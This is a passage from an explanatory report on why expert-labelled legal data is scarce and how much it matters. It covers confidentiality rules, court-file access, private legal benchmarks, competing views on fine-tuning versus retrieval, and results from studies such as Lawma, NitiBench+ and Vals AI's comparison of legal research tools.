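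Free access to every headnote would also improve legal search more than legal advice. A headnote might state the 60-day appeal period, but it wouldn't help a veteran work out whether that period applies to the decision against them. Lawyers answer that kind of question in private, for clients.

### Confidentiality and privilege

In the US, lawyers' duty of confidentiality comes from state rules that mostly follow Model Rule 1.6 of the American Bar Association (ABA). The rule forbids a lawyer to reveal "information relating to the representation of a client" without the client's informed consent, apart from disclosures needed to represent the client and a few exceptions, such as preventing a death. None of the exceptions covers contributing to a dataset. The duty applies to information from any source, including facts in public records, and continues after the lawyer stops acting for the client.

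Attorney-client privilege is narrower. It protects private communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice, and it lets the client refuse to hand them over in court. A client who voluntarily shares a memo with outsiders generally loses that protection, so publishing a frank assessment of a case could give it to the other side. The memos that honestly weigh a client's weak points are therefore the most dangerous to release, although they are also the most useful for training.

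Clients can consent to having their files used for training, but they have little reason to, because they bear the risk while developers and future users get the benefit. A firm would also have to ask each client separately. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the ABA's ethics committee concluded that lawyers need informed consent before entering client information into AI tools that learn from it, and that a standard clause in the engagement letter isn't enough. Training on old files raises much the same concern. Even a client who consents can't waive a confidentiality agreement on behalf of the other party to a deal, or lift a court order that restricts evidence.

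Removing names often fails to conceal the client's identity in the questions that matter most. Suppose someone applies for asylum in the US after the one-year deadline and asks a lawyer whether a serious illness excuses the delay. The answer depends on when they arrived, what the illness was, how long it lasted and how soon they applied afterwards. The underlying claim depends on their nationality and on what happened to them in their home country. A relative or an official from that country might recognise the person from these facts alone. But if these facts are removed too, the lawyer's answer no longer follows from the question.

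A lawyer can do more by changing the facts, such as inventing a different country, illness and set of dates that raise the same legal issue. The official comments on Rule 1.6 allow hypotheticals if there is no reasonable likelihood that a listener could identify the client or the situation. This works well for a test question, but someone has to check that every change leaves the answer correct, so it still takes much of the work of writing a new question.

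The duty of confidentiality restricts disclosure outside a firm more than use within it. A firm can often let its lawyers search past memos with a model if it keeps one client's secrets out of another client's matters. This may help large firms with decades of files a good deal, but it doesn't help outsiders.

The law requires companies to publish some legal material that would otherwise be confidential. The contracts in CUAD, for instance, came from filings with the US securities regulator. They are real and professionally drafted, but they come from companies that have to file them, and they rarely include ordinary leases or employment contracts.

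### Court files

Lawyers also put expert work into the arguments they file in court, and most of those filings are public. The federal courts sell them through an online system, PACER, for 10 cents a page, up to $3 for most documents. The courts waive the fees for anyone who runs up $30 or less in a quarter, and judgments are free. These prices are low for someone following one case, but a researcher who wanted 100,000 briefs of at least 30 pages each would pay $300,000, nearly twice what the annotation for LexRubric cost.

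CourtListener, the free archive, gets around part of this cost because its users can install a browser extension that gives it a copy of each PACER document they buy. But PACER has more than a billion documents, far more than CourtListener. And because people mostly buy documents from cases that interest them, the free collection probably overrepresents famous disputes over routine ones.

State court files are harder still to collect, because no national system covers them. Some courts put their files online, and others require a visit to the courthouse. The files also often contain little worth collecting. An eviction hearing can last a few minutes and end with a form that gives the amount owed and the date by which the tenant must leave. If neither side has a lawyer and the judge gives no written reasons, the file contains no expert answer for a dataset to include.

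Court files also contain private information about people who never chose to publish it. Rule 5.2 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires filers to shorten birth dates to the year, children's names to initials and account numbers to the last four digits. In most immigration and Social Security cases, the public can see the docket and the court's decisions online but has to go to the courthouse to read the rest of the electronic file. This restriction protects people whose files describe illnesses or persecution, but it also makes the lawyers' arguments very hard to collect in bulk. Many people with these kinds of cases can't afford a lawyer and may well ask a chatbot.

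Other countries restrict even court judgments. The UK National Archives publishes them for free but requires a separate licence to analyse them in bulk by computer. Chinese courts have put far fewer judgments online since 2021, which could make datasets like DLawBench harder to build or update.

### Private benchmarks

Some expert answers are out of reach because the organisations that paid for them use them as tests. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, built BigLaw Bench from tasks that resemble the work lawyers bill to clients. Its rubrics give points for what a good answer needs and deduct them for errors, with a separate score for sources. Harvey has published samples but kept most of the tasks private. Thomson Reuters tests its AI assistant, CoCounsel, on tasks for which its attorneys have written ideal answers.

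Both companies therefore wrote the questions, hold the answers and sell a product being tested. They still have good reason to want accurate tests, since a flawed one would mislead their own engineers. But they also choose which results to publish, and outsiders can't tell how typical those are.

Vals AI, a company that tests other companies' models, removes part of this conflict. For its February 2025 comparison of legal AI products, law firms supplied questions and reference answers, and Vals AI kept the dataset private. But the vendors chose which tasks to enter and could withdraw before publication, as LexisNexis did, so the published scores may be somewhat better than those of legal AI products in general.

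Secrecy protects a test from contamination, which occurs when its questions or answers appear in a model's training data, but it also prevents outside lawyers from checking for wrong reference answers, outdated law or rubrics that reward the wrong thing. Publishing a few sample questions helps only a little. Even if the five questions that Drozdov and colleagues published were chosen at random and had no errors, up to 45% of the full set could still contain errors, at 95% confidence. If an independent lawyer privately checked 60 random questions and found no errors, that upper limit would fall below 5%, and the questions could stay secret.

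## Four views of how much the scarcity matters

People who build and study legal AI disagree about how much expert work, such as a lawyer checking 60 secret benchmark questions, matters. Some think it is the main thing legal AI lacks. Others think that general-purpose models with access to the law have made most of it unnecessary, or that models can now do it themselves. Others doubt that more of the same data would help, because they think current tests measure the wrong things. Several of these people sell products whose value depends on which view is right.

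### Expert work is the missing ingredient

The lawyers and computer scientists who built LegalBench are probably the best-known supporters of this view. Guha, Nyarko and colleagues (2023), in *LEGALBENCH*, wrote that legal professionals have "an essential role to play" in both assessing and developing language models for law. The full argument goes roughly like this:

1. A model can learn a legal task, and a tester can find out whether it has, only from examples that separate good legal work from bad.
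2. Raw legal text rarely makes that separation for the questions people ask.
3. Only people with legal training can make it reliably.
4. Their time is expensive, so they have made it for very few tasks.
5. The shortage therefore limits both how good models get and how much anyone can know about them, and more expert work is the most direct remedy.

The LegalBench team focuses mostly on testing. In their later chapter on benchmarks, Guha and colleagues compare testing a model to running a clinical trial or crash-testing a car, and they call the lack of benchmarks an important obstacle to trusting AI in specialised fields. They also say that benchmarks tend to reflect the priorities of institutions that can afford to build them. If so, good tests are likely to exist for work on commercial contracts long before they exist for work on eviction notices.

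*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026) describes what can happen when a team builds a dataset without legal experts. One dataset for testing legal search took the facts of Indian Supreme Court cases and counted the cases and statutes the lawyers had cited as correct results. Its makers explained that involving legal experts would have taken a lot of money and time. But lawyers often cite a case for a point of law, whatever its facts. *Donoghue v Stevenson* concerned a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer with a decomposed snail in it, and courts around the world still cite it in cases that have nothing to do with snails or drinks. A search tool could therefore do well on such a test and be of little use to a lawyer.

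Butler and Butler work at Isaacus, which makes search models for legal text, so they have an interest in the conclusion. They regard most of LegalBench as fairly trivial yes-or-no classification, so people who agree that experts are essential evidently still disagree about what those experts should produce.

The claim about training has different supporters, including *LegalOne* (2026), a paper on a family of small legal models. The paper concedes that existing legal models lag well behind the leading general ones, and leaves them out of its comparison for that reason. But it argues that carefully chosen legal data lets a small model do work that would otherwise need a far larger one. This is weaker than saying that models can't learn legal tasks without expert examples. It implies that legal data saves computing, and that a developer who can afford the largest models might manage without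 it.

### General models with access to the law are enough

Artificial Lawyer's *Law Punx* (2025) contains the clearest statement of the opposite view, in an interview with Scott Stevenson of Spellbook, which sells contract-review software. Spellbook was among the first companies to fine-tune large language models for legal work, in 2022. Stevenson now thinks the technique is "highly, highly, highly overrated". He reasons roughly as follows:

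1. General models can already supply the reasoning that most legal work needs.
2. What they lack is reliable knowledge of particular laws and documents.
3. Training is a poor way to supply that knowledge, because a model compresses what it reads, loses detail and learns nothing about later changes.
4. Retrieval supplies the current text, along with citations that a lawyer can check.
5. Developers should therefore put their effort into fetching the right sources and into the software around the model, and only rarely into special legal training.

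The appeal deadline shows why this is attractive. Rule 4 is free to read, and a model that finds it and reads as far as the paragraph on federal agencies can answer correctly without having seen an expert answer to any similar question. If the deadline changed, a system with an up-to-date source would find the new text, while a fine-tuned model might keep giving the old deadline.

Stevenson also points to how fast general models improve. Bloomberg spent perhaps a couple of million dollars, by his estimate, training a model for finance that GPT-4 then outperformed. CMS, an international law firm, agrees in *Small but mighty* (2026) that larger general models often overtake specialised ones quickly, though it thinks models trained on one firm's private knowledge may keep their advantage longer. Legora, another legal AI company, chose in 2023 to build on every leading model rather than fine-tune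 its own, according to Pigment. If general models keep improving this fast, an expensive legal dataset may not give its owner an advantage for long.

Some lawyers reach a similar conclusion from practice. Zack Shapiro, who runs a small New York firm, wrote an article about using Anthropic's Claude in place of specialist legal software, and it drew over 7 million views. In a passage reprinted in Artificial Lawyer's *Lawyer Uses Claude Skills, Legal World Loses It…* (2026), he describes writing instruction files that encode his analytical frameworks, preferred formats and judgment. Law Bytes' *Zack Shapiro on the Claude AI Native Law Firm* (2026) summarises his argument that the general service is already powerful enough to transform legal practice. Expertise still matters a great deal in his account, but the lawyer supplies it as written instructions and doesn't need a dataset of labelled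 examples. A columnist for Slaw, a Canadian legal magazine, takes the possibility seriously but warns that three reports from users "hardly prove" it.

Zuva, a legal software company, replies in *The Claude Native Law Firm* that a general model is like a pot and a specialised product is like a rice cooker. A good cook can make almost anything in a pot, but someone who cooks a lot of rice will get more consistent results from a rice cooker. Zuva sells a specialised product, but its comparison does draw attention to Shapiro's expertise. He can write precise legal instructions and notice when the result is wrong, but a tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction notice probably can't do either.

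Klem and Al (2025) also defend a version of this view in *LLMs for LLMs*, which proposes carefully structured prompts as an alternative to expensive fine-tuning. They tested their method on CUAD's labelled contracts. Because they lacked legal expertise, they refined their prompts only on questions whose answers a layperson could check, such as the names of the parties and the date of the agreement. They did not use legal training data, but they still needed other people's expert labels to test the method.

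Retrieval may also need expert data, which is why Ross Intelligence bought its memos. Newer models can search repeatedly and read what they find, which probably reduces this need but may not remove it. The survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) takes the more traditional position that general models often lack legal knowledge and that legal models typically need further pretraining on legal text. General models have improved a lot since the survey appeared, so its position may already be out of date.

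Stevenson's own company, Spellbook, also depends on lawyers' judgments. It tracks how often lawyers accept the edits it suggests, and he puts the rate at 60%, up from perhaps 5% at launch. Each acceptance or rejection is a small expert annotation that Spellbook gets as a by-product of selling its software. A legal aid group with no such product can't easily collect data this way.

### Models can write the questions and grade the answers

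Others accept that legal AI needs labelled data but deny that lawyers have to produce most of it. Their argument has three premises: a model given written instructions can label or grade legal text about as well as a trained person, at least on some tasks; it can do so at a tiny fraction of the cost; and experts can measure its error rate by checking a random sample. If all three are true, a very large dataset needs only a small amount of expert time.

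An early step in this direction was *Unlocking Practical Applications in Legal Domain* (2023), in which a GPT model labelled sentences from court opinions, contracts and statutes using only short definitions of the labels. In *Are Manual Annotations Necessary for Statutory Interpretations Retrieval?* (2025), Smywiński-Pohl, Libal and colleagues ask how far a model can take over the harder job of finding sentences in judgments that explain a legal term, for instance whether a bicycle counts as a "vehicle" under a sign that bans vehicles from a park. Annotators have to start again for each new term, so there is a strong reason to automate this work.

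In earlier work, Savelka and colleagues gave GPT-4 the annotation guidelines and let it label sentences by itself, and they judged its work similar to that of well-trained students. Gray and colleagues were more cautious and had their model only suggest labels, leaving the final choice to people. This makes experts faster, but somebody still has to read every sentence, so it saves much less time than fully automatic labeling.

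Using a model to grade may save even more of lawyers' time. In 2026, Harvey trained a model called Tenet on about 1,750 practice tasks, with rubrics averaging about 50 criteria, and used a model grader. One pass through the training involved more than 10,000 attempts, or roughly 500,000 yes-or-no grading decisions. At one minute each, these would take lawyers over 8,000 hours.

Checking a sample also takes little expert time, but it can miss errors concentrated in one area of law. Suppose a model wrote all 51,000 questions for a test of US federal and state law, with 100 per field in each jurisdiction. Writing them would take experts about 153,000 hours, at three hours each. If experts checked 300 of the model's questions at random and found no errors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the whole set was wrong. But if all 100 answers on evictions in Ohio were wrong, there would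 still be a 55% chance that the sample contained none of them. To catch errors like these, experts would need to check some questions from every field in every state, which means thousands of questions instead of hundreds.

Guha and colleagues raise a more basic objection, asking whether it is reasonable to trust the most advanced models to judge other models' answers if they struggle to answer legal questions accurately themselves. One reply is that grading is easier than answering because the grader has a rubric or reference answer. Butler and Butler used a model grader and credit its accuracy to a clear rubric and yes-or-no outcomes. That reply seems right when an expert has written the rubric. But if models write the question, the rubric and the answer, all three may contain the same misreading of the law, and nothing in the process would reveal it.

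Some labelling is also much harder than the rest. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) cites claims that models can match students and experts at annotation. It then turns to deciding whether a specialised legal example fits an abstract principle, which even experts find difficult. A model's success at sorting contract clauses is weak evidence that it can do this harder task.

### More of the same data would not help much

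Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2024), in *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications*, start from how hard different legal tasks are to evaluate. Sorting requests for legal help by area of law is fairly easy, because lawyers mostly agree on the label and the request contains what they need to choose it. Drafting a court filing is hard, because reasonable lawyers would choose different strategies and no single version is correct. They think the tasks that would change the profession most also tend to be the hardest to evaluate. Their case against collecting more fixed-answer questions can be put like this:

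1. A test score is useful only if the test measures what people need the model to do, a property known as construct validity.
2. Exam-style tests mostly reward knowledge of legal subjects, which is what language models are especially good at.
3. Lawyers' work depends heavily on practical skill and judgment, which these tests measure poorly.
4. Competent lawyers can disagree about what good work looks like, so one fixed label often can't capture it.
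5. More questions of this kind would make scores more precise without making them much more relevant.

Their main example is the bar exam. They write that passing it doesn't make a model as capable as a lawyer, because "it is not a lawyer's job to answer bar exam questions all day". A bigger exam wouldn't fix this. A hundred times as many questions would make the standard error ten times smaller, but if the exam mainly measures recall, it would only measure recall more precisely.

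Kapoor and colleagues still want lawyers to help design tests, and they want researchers to study how people, including those without legal training, use these systems in practice. They also favour narrow uses where the right answer is clear. The US Social Security Administration, for instance, has software that flags a denial of benefits if it fails to address a medical claim the applicant made. Everything needed to check that is in the application and the decision.

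Taranukhin and Shwartz agree that current scores measure the wrong thing, and would instead check whether valid law supports each important claim for the particular user. But they reject the argument that law is too contested to label. Where valid authorities conflict, annotators would record the question as unsettled, and a model would lose credit for presenting one side as settled law. This answers much of the worry about disagreement well, although it works better for statements of law than for matters of strategy or style. Their proposal still calls for more expert work, in a different form, and they estimate that a first set of 250 questions would take 125 to 250 expert hours.

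Liao and colleagues, who study the extraction of legal arguments, also worry about the form of the labels. Researchers in that field divide up arguments according to different theories. In the appeal example, the paragraph on federal agencies might count as a "rebuttal" of the 30-day rule under the Toulmin model, as an "exception" under the Carneades model, and as just another premise in a simpler scheme. Anyone combining three datasets labelled in these ways would have to redo much of the labelling.

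### Which views can be held together

Harvey has acted on several of these views. At first it thought that general models reasoned well but lacked legal knowledge, so it worked with OpenAI on a custom model. They added the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of data as they expanded the model to cover all US case law. In May 2025, Harvey announced that it would also use models from Anthropic and Google (Harvey, 2025). It said general models had improved so much at basic legal reasoning that it could concentrate on carrying out tasks and using law firms' own knowledge. It then trained Tenet and called human expert data "a crucial component" of the work, alongside model-written data that experts reviewed and corrected.

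Harvey trained its two models for different purposes, so the company did not necessarily change its mind twice. It built the case-law model to absorb legal knowledge, which is the use of training that Stevenson attacks. It trained Tenet by scoring its attempts at long tasks, and Stevenson allows that such training may be useful for agents. It is consistent to think that retrieval should supply the law and that a model should learn how to use it through training with expert-written rubrics. One can also think, as Harvey evidently does, that models should write some of the training data and do the grading.

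Supporting expert data also fits well with doubting fixed-answer tests. Peter Henderson co-wrote both the LegalBench paper and the critique with Kapoor and Narayanan, which praises LegalBench for involving legal professionals. Someone could also believe that general models need no special legal training but that only expert-made tests can show whether they are good enough.

Some companies both prefer general models and doubt benchmarks. These views are harder to reconcile, because if benchmarks reveal little about legal work, a general model's higher scores on them are weak evidence that it is better at that work. DraftWise's *Large language models in legaltech* argues that general commercial models can still beat fine-tuned ones at legal reasoning, and that benchmarks miss negotiation skills and the needs of particular clients. Stevenson thinks contract review has no objective answer in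 most cases, yet he cites legal benchmarks on which public models beat Harvey's earlier model.

Other combinations of these views are contradictory. If models can't become accurate without expert labels, better general models can't make those labels unnecessary. And if there is no agreed standard for good legal work, neither a model nor a human can grade it correctly.

### Five questions that divide them

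The most useful evidence on whether expert-labelled data makes models more accurate comes from comparing the same model with and without training on such data, and then comparing the trained model with the next general one. If the trained model's advantage disappears within months, Stevenson could be right about how to spend a budget even though the training worked.

A second dispute is about whether benchmarks reveal reliability. Guha and colleagues' position depends on good scores predicting good work on real questions, at least when experts design the test. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that exam scores predict such work. Their doubt would be better supported if models with high scores still did badly when ordinary people described their own problems.

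How much the scarcity matters also depends on whether legal experts agree on what a good answer is. If they mostly do, a reference answer is a sound basis for training and testing. If they disagree at random, having several experts per question would help. But if they disagree because the law is unsettled or clients want different things, averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

Whether models can replace experts depends partly on the job. A model might grade well with an expert's rubric but write poor rubrics itself, or label ordinary contracts well but fail on unusual ones. The case for model-made data depends on its mistakes being rare and spread out enough that checking a sample would reveal them.

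The last question is whether checking catches the errors. Stevenson relies on lawyers to check citations, and supporters of model-made data rely on experts to check samples. The 30-day answer could get past either check, because a hurried checker might confirm only that the rule it cites exists.

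## Whether expert-labelled data makes models more accurate

Expert labels can make a model much more accurate at a narrow task with fixed categories, and a few hundred to a thousand labels are often enough. The gains are smaller and less predictable when developers train a model on law in general and then ask it open questions. For open questions, access to the text of the law and the strength of the underlying model often matter more than expert labels.

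### How a few hundred labels change a model

One legal task is to decide whether the US Supreme Court overruled one of its own precedents in a given case. A model with no training on this task can still attempt it by reading the opinion and assigning probabilities to "yes" and "no". Fine-tuning trains the model on opinions that an expert has already labelled. The penalty for each opinion is usually −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the expert's answer. The penalty is 1.61 at *p* = 0.2 and 0.11 at *p* = 0.9. The training program makes small adjustments to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the average penalty. It repeats this across all the examples, often several times.

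Pretraining has already taught the model most of what it needs to read a judgment, which a few hundred examples could never do. The model usually still has to learn the convention the experts followed. For this task, the instructions count a precedent that the majority calls "disapproved", but not one that it merely distinguishes, that is, treats as too different to control the outcome. There are only two possible labels, so a few hundred examples show fairly well which precedents count, and the same rule applies to new opinions.

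Answers to open questions carry over less easily to new questions. An approved answer to the question about appealing against the Department of Veterans Affairs may encourage a model to look for exceptions, but it doesn't explain when illness excuses a late asylum application. A developer could collect thousands of such answers without covering the rule a particular user needs.

### Lawma

In *Lawma*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Nanda and colleagues (2024) tested fine-tuning on 260 classification tasks, including the one about overruled precedents. They took the labels from two databases in which scholars had coded features of decisions by the Supreme Court and the federal courts of appeals. They matched these labels to the text of 24,916 cases and wrote each task as a multiple-choice question. They also removed some questions with the most common answer, so that always choosing it would score at most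 50% on any task.

They then fine-tuned open models of several sizes on about 553,000 examples and compared them with general models that received only instructions.

| Model | Trained on these tasks? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest answer | No | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No | 78% |
| Lawma 135M (135 million parameters) | Yes | About 82% |
| Lawma 8B (8 billion) | Yes | 86% |
| Lawma 70B (70 billion) | Yes | 88% |

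Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of the general models, ahead of GPT-4.5. Lawma 70B had an error rate of 12%, compared with 22% for Claude. The smallest model, which can run on an ordinary laptop, also beat every commercial model in the comparison.

Few researchers have half a million labels, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also measured how accuracy rises with the number of labels. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each of ten tasks, using 10, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000 labels, and repeated every run with five random selections of examples. With 1,000 labels or fewer, the small model matched or beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet on seven of the ten tasks, and its accuracy was still rising at 1,000.

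The conference version of *Lawma* puts the number of labelled examples usually needed to overtake the commercial models at a few dozen to a few hundred. The latest version, from April 2025, puts it at a few hundred to a thousand, which is the safer figure for planning. Even that takes little labour by the standards of legal data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that research assistants can label dozens of examples an hour. At 24 an hour, 1,000 labels would take about 42 hours, less than 2% of the labour that went into PLAWBENCH's 850 questions.

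Putting labelled examples in the prompt did not work as well as training on them. Fifteen examples did not help Llama 3.3 70B, probably in part because court opinions are so long.

The labels also need to be for the right task. When the team trained the 8-billion-parameter model only on court of appeals tasks, its accuracy on Supreme Court tasks rose from 50% to 64%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 16 points higher with no such training, and the version trained on Supreme Court labels scored 25 points higher. If labels transfer this imperfectly between two sets of US federal appeals, they would probably help less with leases or immigration forms.

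Even the fine-tuned models matched the recorded labels less often than human coders agreed with each other. Across the court of appeals tasks, the gap for Lawma 8B was 7.6 percentage points. On one measure of whether a decision was liberal or conservative, coders agreed 94% of the time, while the model matched the label about 80% of the time. Coders disagreed so rarely on this measure that noisy labels can explain only a small part of the model's errors.

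### Whether the advantage survives newer models

The general models that Lawma beat date from early 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with 2026 models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues expected larger general models to improve only modestly on these tasks, because GPT-4.5 did only slightly better than GPT-4o. This forecast may have been too pessimistic, because much of the progress since then has come from better training after pretraining.

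The tests closest to this question give mixed results. A version of *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) that includes later models compares a fine-tuned Llama model of 3 billion parameters with Claude Opus 4.6 on two fixed-category datasets, neither of which consists of court opinions. Even with five examples in its prompt, Claude scored 3.7 points lower than the Llama model on one dataset and 3.3 points lower on the other. The test sets had only 400 and 533 items, so chance could explain much of both gaps.

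*LAMUS* (2026) is closer to law. It studies how to classify sentences in US judgments by their role in the argument, and recommends a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, which reached 85.3% accuracy, over prompting alone. Adding examples to the prompt did not help in Lawma, and here it consistently lowered accuracy.

A study from outside law shows that a fine-tuned model's advantage depends on which general model it is compared with. In *Reading Anxiety or Reading the Label?* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect anxiety in social media posts narrowly beat GPT-5.6 Luna but lost to the strongest general model in the comparison by more than three points. Lawma's ten-point lead has probably shrunk in the same way, and it may have disappeared on some tasks.

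A small model could still be the better choice even if it is only about as accurate as a large one, because it costs very little to run and a law firm can keep it on its own machines, which helps with confidentiality. *A Few Good Clauses* (2026) cites earlier evaluations in which large general models did at least as well as human reviewers, and examines whether a smaller model that an organisation hosts itself could be similarly useful for extracting information from contracts.

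### The record of specialised legal models

Most "legal models" have a weaker record than Lawma, which specialises in particular tasks. They specialise in law as a whole, usually through further pretraining on legal text and a broad mixture of legal exercises.

In an influential early test, Zheng and colleagues (2021) built CaseHOLD, a set of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions about which holding a case is cited for. A small model pretrained on roughly 3.5 million US court decisions scored about seven points higher than a general model of the same design. The gain was much smaller on easier legal tasks. They concluded that legal pretraining helps most when a task is hard and similar to the pretraining text.

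In 2024, Niklaus and colleagues released LawInstruct, with 12 million training examples from 17 jurisdictions. Training on it raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score on LegalBench, a benchmark by Guha and colleagues, by 8 points, or 16%, which implies a rise from about 50% to 58%. The benefit did not hold for every task and model size. General models have since scored far higher on LegalBench, with the best reaching almost 89% by October 2026, though under a different set-up.

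The SaulLM models, also from 2024, are open Mistral models further pretrained on very large collections of legal text and then trained on legal instructions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested the 54-billion-parameter version on their classification tasks. It beat the model it was built from by 4 points but did worse than Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller general model. Starting from a better general model would therefore have helped more than the legal training did.

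Newer legal models score higher than older ones, though they rarely score highest. *ChJGBench* (2026) compares models that write Chinese court judgments. WisdomInterrogatory, an older Chinese legal model, finished last on all five measures for criminal cases. LegalOne, a small, newer legal model, beat GPT-5.4 on three of the five and nearly tied with the leader on naming the right charge (0.973 against 0.977). But on each measure, at least one general model scored higher than LegalOne, and the gap was wider for setting the fine (0.564 against Gemini 3 Pro's 0.611). This is still a good result for a small model, and it fits the LegalOne team's argument that legal data can replace some computing power.

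None of these comparisons isolates the effect of expert labels. Further pretraining uses mostly raw text, and the exercises often come from public datasets or from other models. The comparisons show what developers' usual legal training achieves, but spending the same money on lawyers' answers might produce different results.

### Reinforcement learning and the source of the reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, called rewards, for its own answers. In mathematics, a program can often compute the reward by checking the final answer, but in law a model grader usually scores the answer against an expert's rubric.

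Harvey built its Tenet model this way from Kimi K3, an open model. Each practice task contains a partner's request, a file of documents and a rubric. The reward combines the share of criteria that an attempt meets with the number of legal issues it resolves, plus a bonus for meeting every criterion. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group:

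*A* = (*r* − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt, and *A*, its advantage, determines how strongly training makes similar attempts more or less likely. Suppose four answers to the question about appealing against the Department earn rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Their advantages are about −0.9, −0.9, 0.3 and 1.5, so training moves the model towards the answer that included the 60-day rule. But if all four answers give 30 days and earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. A rubric therefore helps only if the model already gets some attempts partly right, so the value of even excellent expert data depends on how strong the starting model is.

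Harvey reports that Tenet completes almost twice as many held-out tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, a gain of 9 percentage points. These figures imply a rise from roughly 10% to 19%, so Tenet still misses at least one criterion on about four tasks in five. The gain was only 2 points on a related set of contract tasks. On the hard questions of PRBench, a test of professional reasoning from another company, the score rose from 36.0% to 36.8%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Harvey also reports gains on two outside tests of agents doing legal work. As with Lawma, the benefit seems largest where the test resembles the training, although here it also extends to some similar work.

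Thomson Reuters owns decades of expert writing, which gives it an unusual advantage in generating rewards for training models. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues describe how the company adapted Qwen3.5-397B, an open general model. At one stage, a language model reads an expert-written document and writes a question that the document answers. Other models attempt the question without seeing the document, and a grader that can see it picks the better answer. The document serves as an answer key at no extra annotation cost. This is close to what Ross wanted to do with headnotes, except that Thomson Reuters owns the material.

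Its later reinforcement learning uses rubrics from subject experts and some automated checks, such as whether a citation is real. Chen and colleagues also test their model graders for noise by having them score the same answer several times. If repeated scores for one answer vary about as much as scores for different answers, the reward is mostly noise and training on it would accomplish little.

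The finished model averaged 78.4% on the company's set of legal tests, up from 73.3% for Qwen3.5 and level with Claude Opus 4.8 at 78.3%. The largest rise was on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, from 70.6% to 85.7% under Thomson Reuters' scoring. It is impossible to tell how much of these substantial gains came from expert rubrics, because the company also continued the model's pretraining on 200 billion tokens and used several other kinds of training. The final training run cost under $450,000, but the whole programme cost about $40 million, which few universities or legal aid groups could afford.

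### Labels compared with access to the law

Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026), in *NitiBench+*, provide unusually good evidence on what a model lacks when it gets a legal question wrong. They asked models to give a verdict, reasons and the relevant sections of law for 1,670 disputes from the decisions of three Thai courts. Each model answered from memory, then with a search tool, and then with the exact sections the court had relied on. A panel of three models scored the answers from 0 to 10 using the rubric for Thailand's bar exam.

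They also varied which version of the law the models were given. In one case from 2014, a woman had died without a spouse, children, parents or named beneficiary, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the Social Security Fund. The law at the time did not allow siblings to inherit it, but a 2015 amendment did. A model given today's text therefore produces the wrong answer, that the sister should win, even though it cites the right section.

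| What changed | Effect on the 10-point score |
|---|---|
| Supplying the court's sections instead of relying on memory, 13 open models | +0.8 to +2.4 |
| The same, for Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.6 |
| Supplying today's text when the law has since been amended | −0.25 |
| Leaving out law that has since been repealed | −0.79 |
| Legal training of GLM 5.3 Flash, with search | +0.63 |
| Thai legal training of Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, with search | −0.58 |
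| Replacing Qwen3-8B with the newer Qwen3.8 27B, court's sections supplied | +3.5 |

Outdated text lowered scores by 0.45 points on average when an amendment had changed the rule at issue, and not at all when it had changed only the wording. These averages are modest, but they combine many answers that barely changed with some, like the one for the sister, that became wrong.

Supplying the court's sections gives a model more help than any real user could, so the result is roughly the best that good retrieval could achieve. Search alone helped 27 of the 33 models in the wider comparison, by up to 2.6 points. The six that got worse either rarely used the search tool or could not use its results. Strong models had less to gain because they had already learned a lot of Thai law. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory, higher than any open model scored with search.

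Akarajaradwong and colleagues also compared nine models that had extra Thai or legal training with a similar model that lacked it. The training added little knowledge of statutes, and two small models gained only about half a point when answering from memory. OpenThai 2.0 Legal stopped using the search tool, which explains its lower score in the table. The encouraging exception was GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which got slightly worse at answering from memory but better at searching and at applying the sections it received. This is some evidence for combining retrieval with training in how to use the law.

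That exception is limited evidence. In the November 2026 results for Legal Research Bench, the US test from Drozdov and colleagues, a model listed as GLM Legal scored 41.8%, below the 45.2% scored by the general GLM 5.3 Flash. It is unclear from the leaderboard whether GLM Legal is the same model that the Thai team tested. The scores imply that the test had 208 questions, so the gap is only seven answers and could easily be due to chance.

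### Legal products against ChatGPT

A related question for lawyers choosing software is whether a specialised product beats a general one. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) compared three legal research products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with ChatGPT and with lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions on US law with reference answers. Lawyers and law librarians marked the responses without knowing who or what had written them. Half of the overall score was for accuracy, 40% for the quality of the sources and 10% for presentation.

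The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, as did ChatGPT. The legal products scored 6 points higher on sources, which Vals AI attributes to their legal databases. ChatGPT did better on sources only for questions that needed very recent information, presumably because it could search the open web. If the legal products had specialised training, it gave them no visible advantage in accuracy, though the study did not test training separately from the rest of each product.

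The lawyers scored 69% overall, below all four AI products, which scored 74% to 78%. This probably understates their performance somewhat, because they wrote shorter answers that left out some points in the reference answers. The lawyers still did better than the AI products on four of the ten types of question, particularly where context and judgment mattered.

The market leaders, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, also did not take part in the study, and vLex withdrew before publication, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI collected the responses in July 2025, so they reflect much older models than those now in use. Vals AI also had a commercial relationship with at least one participant.

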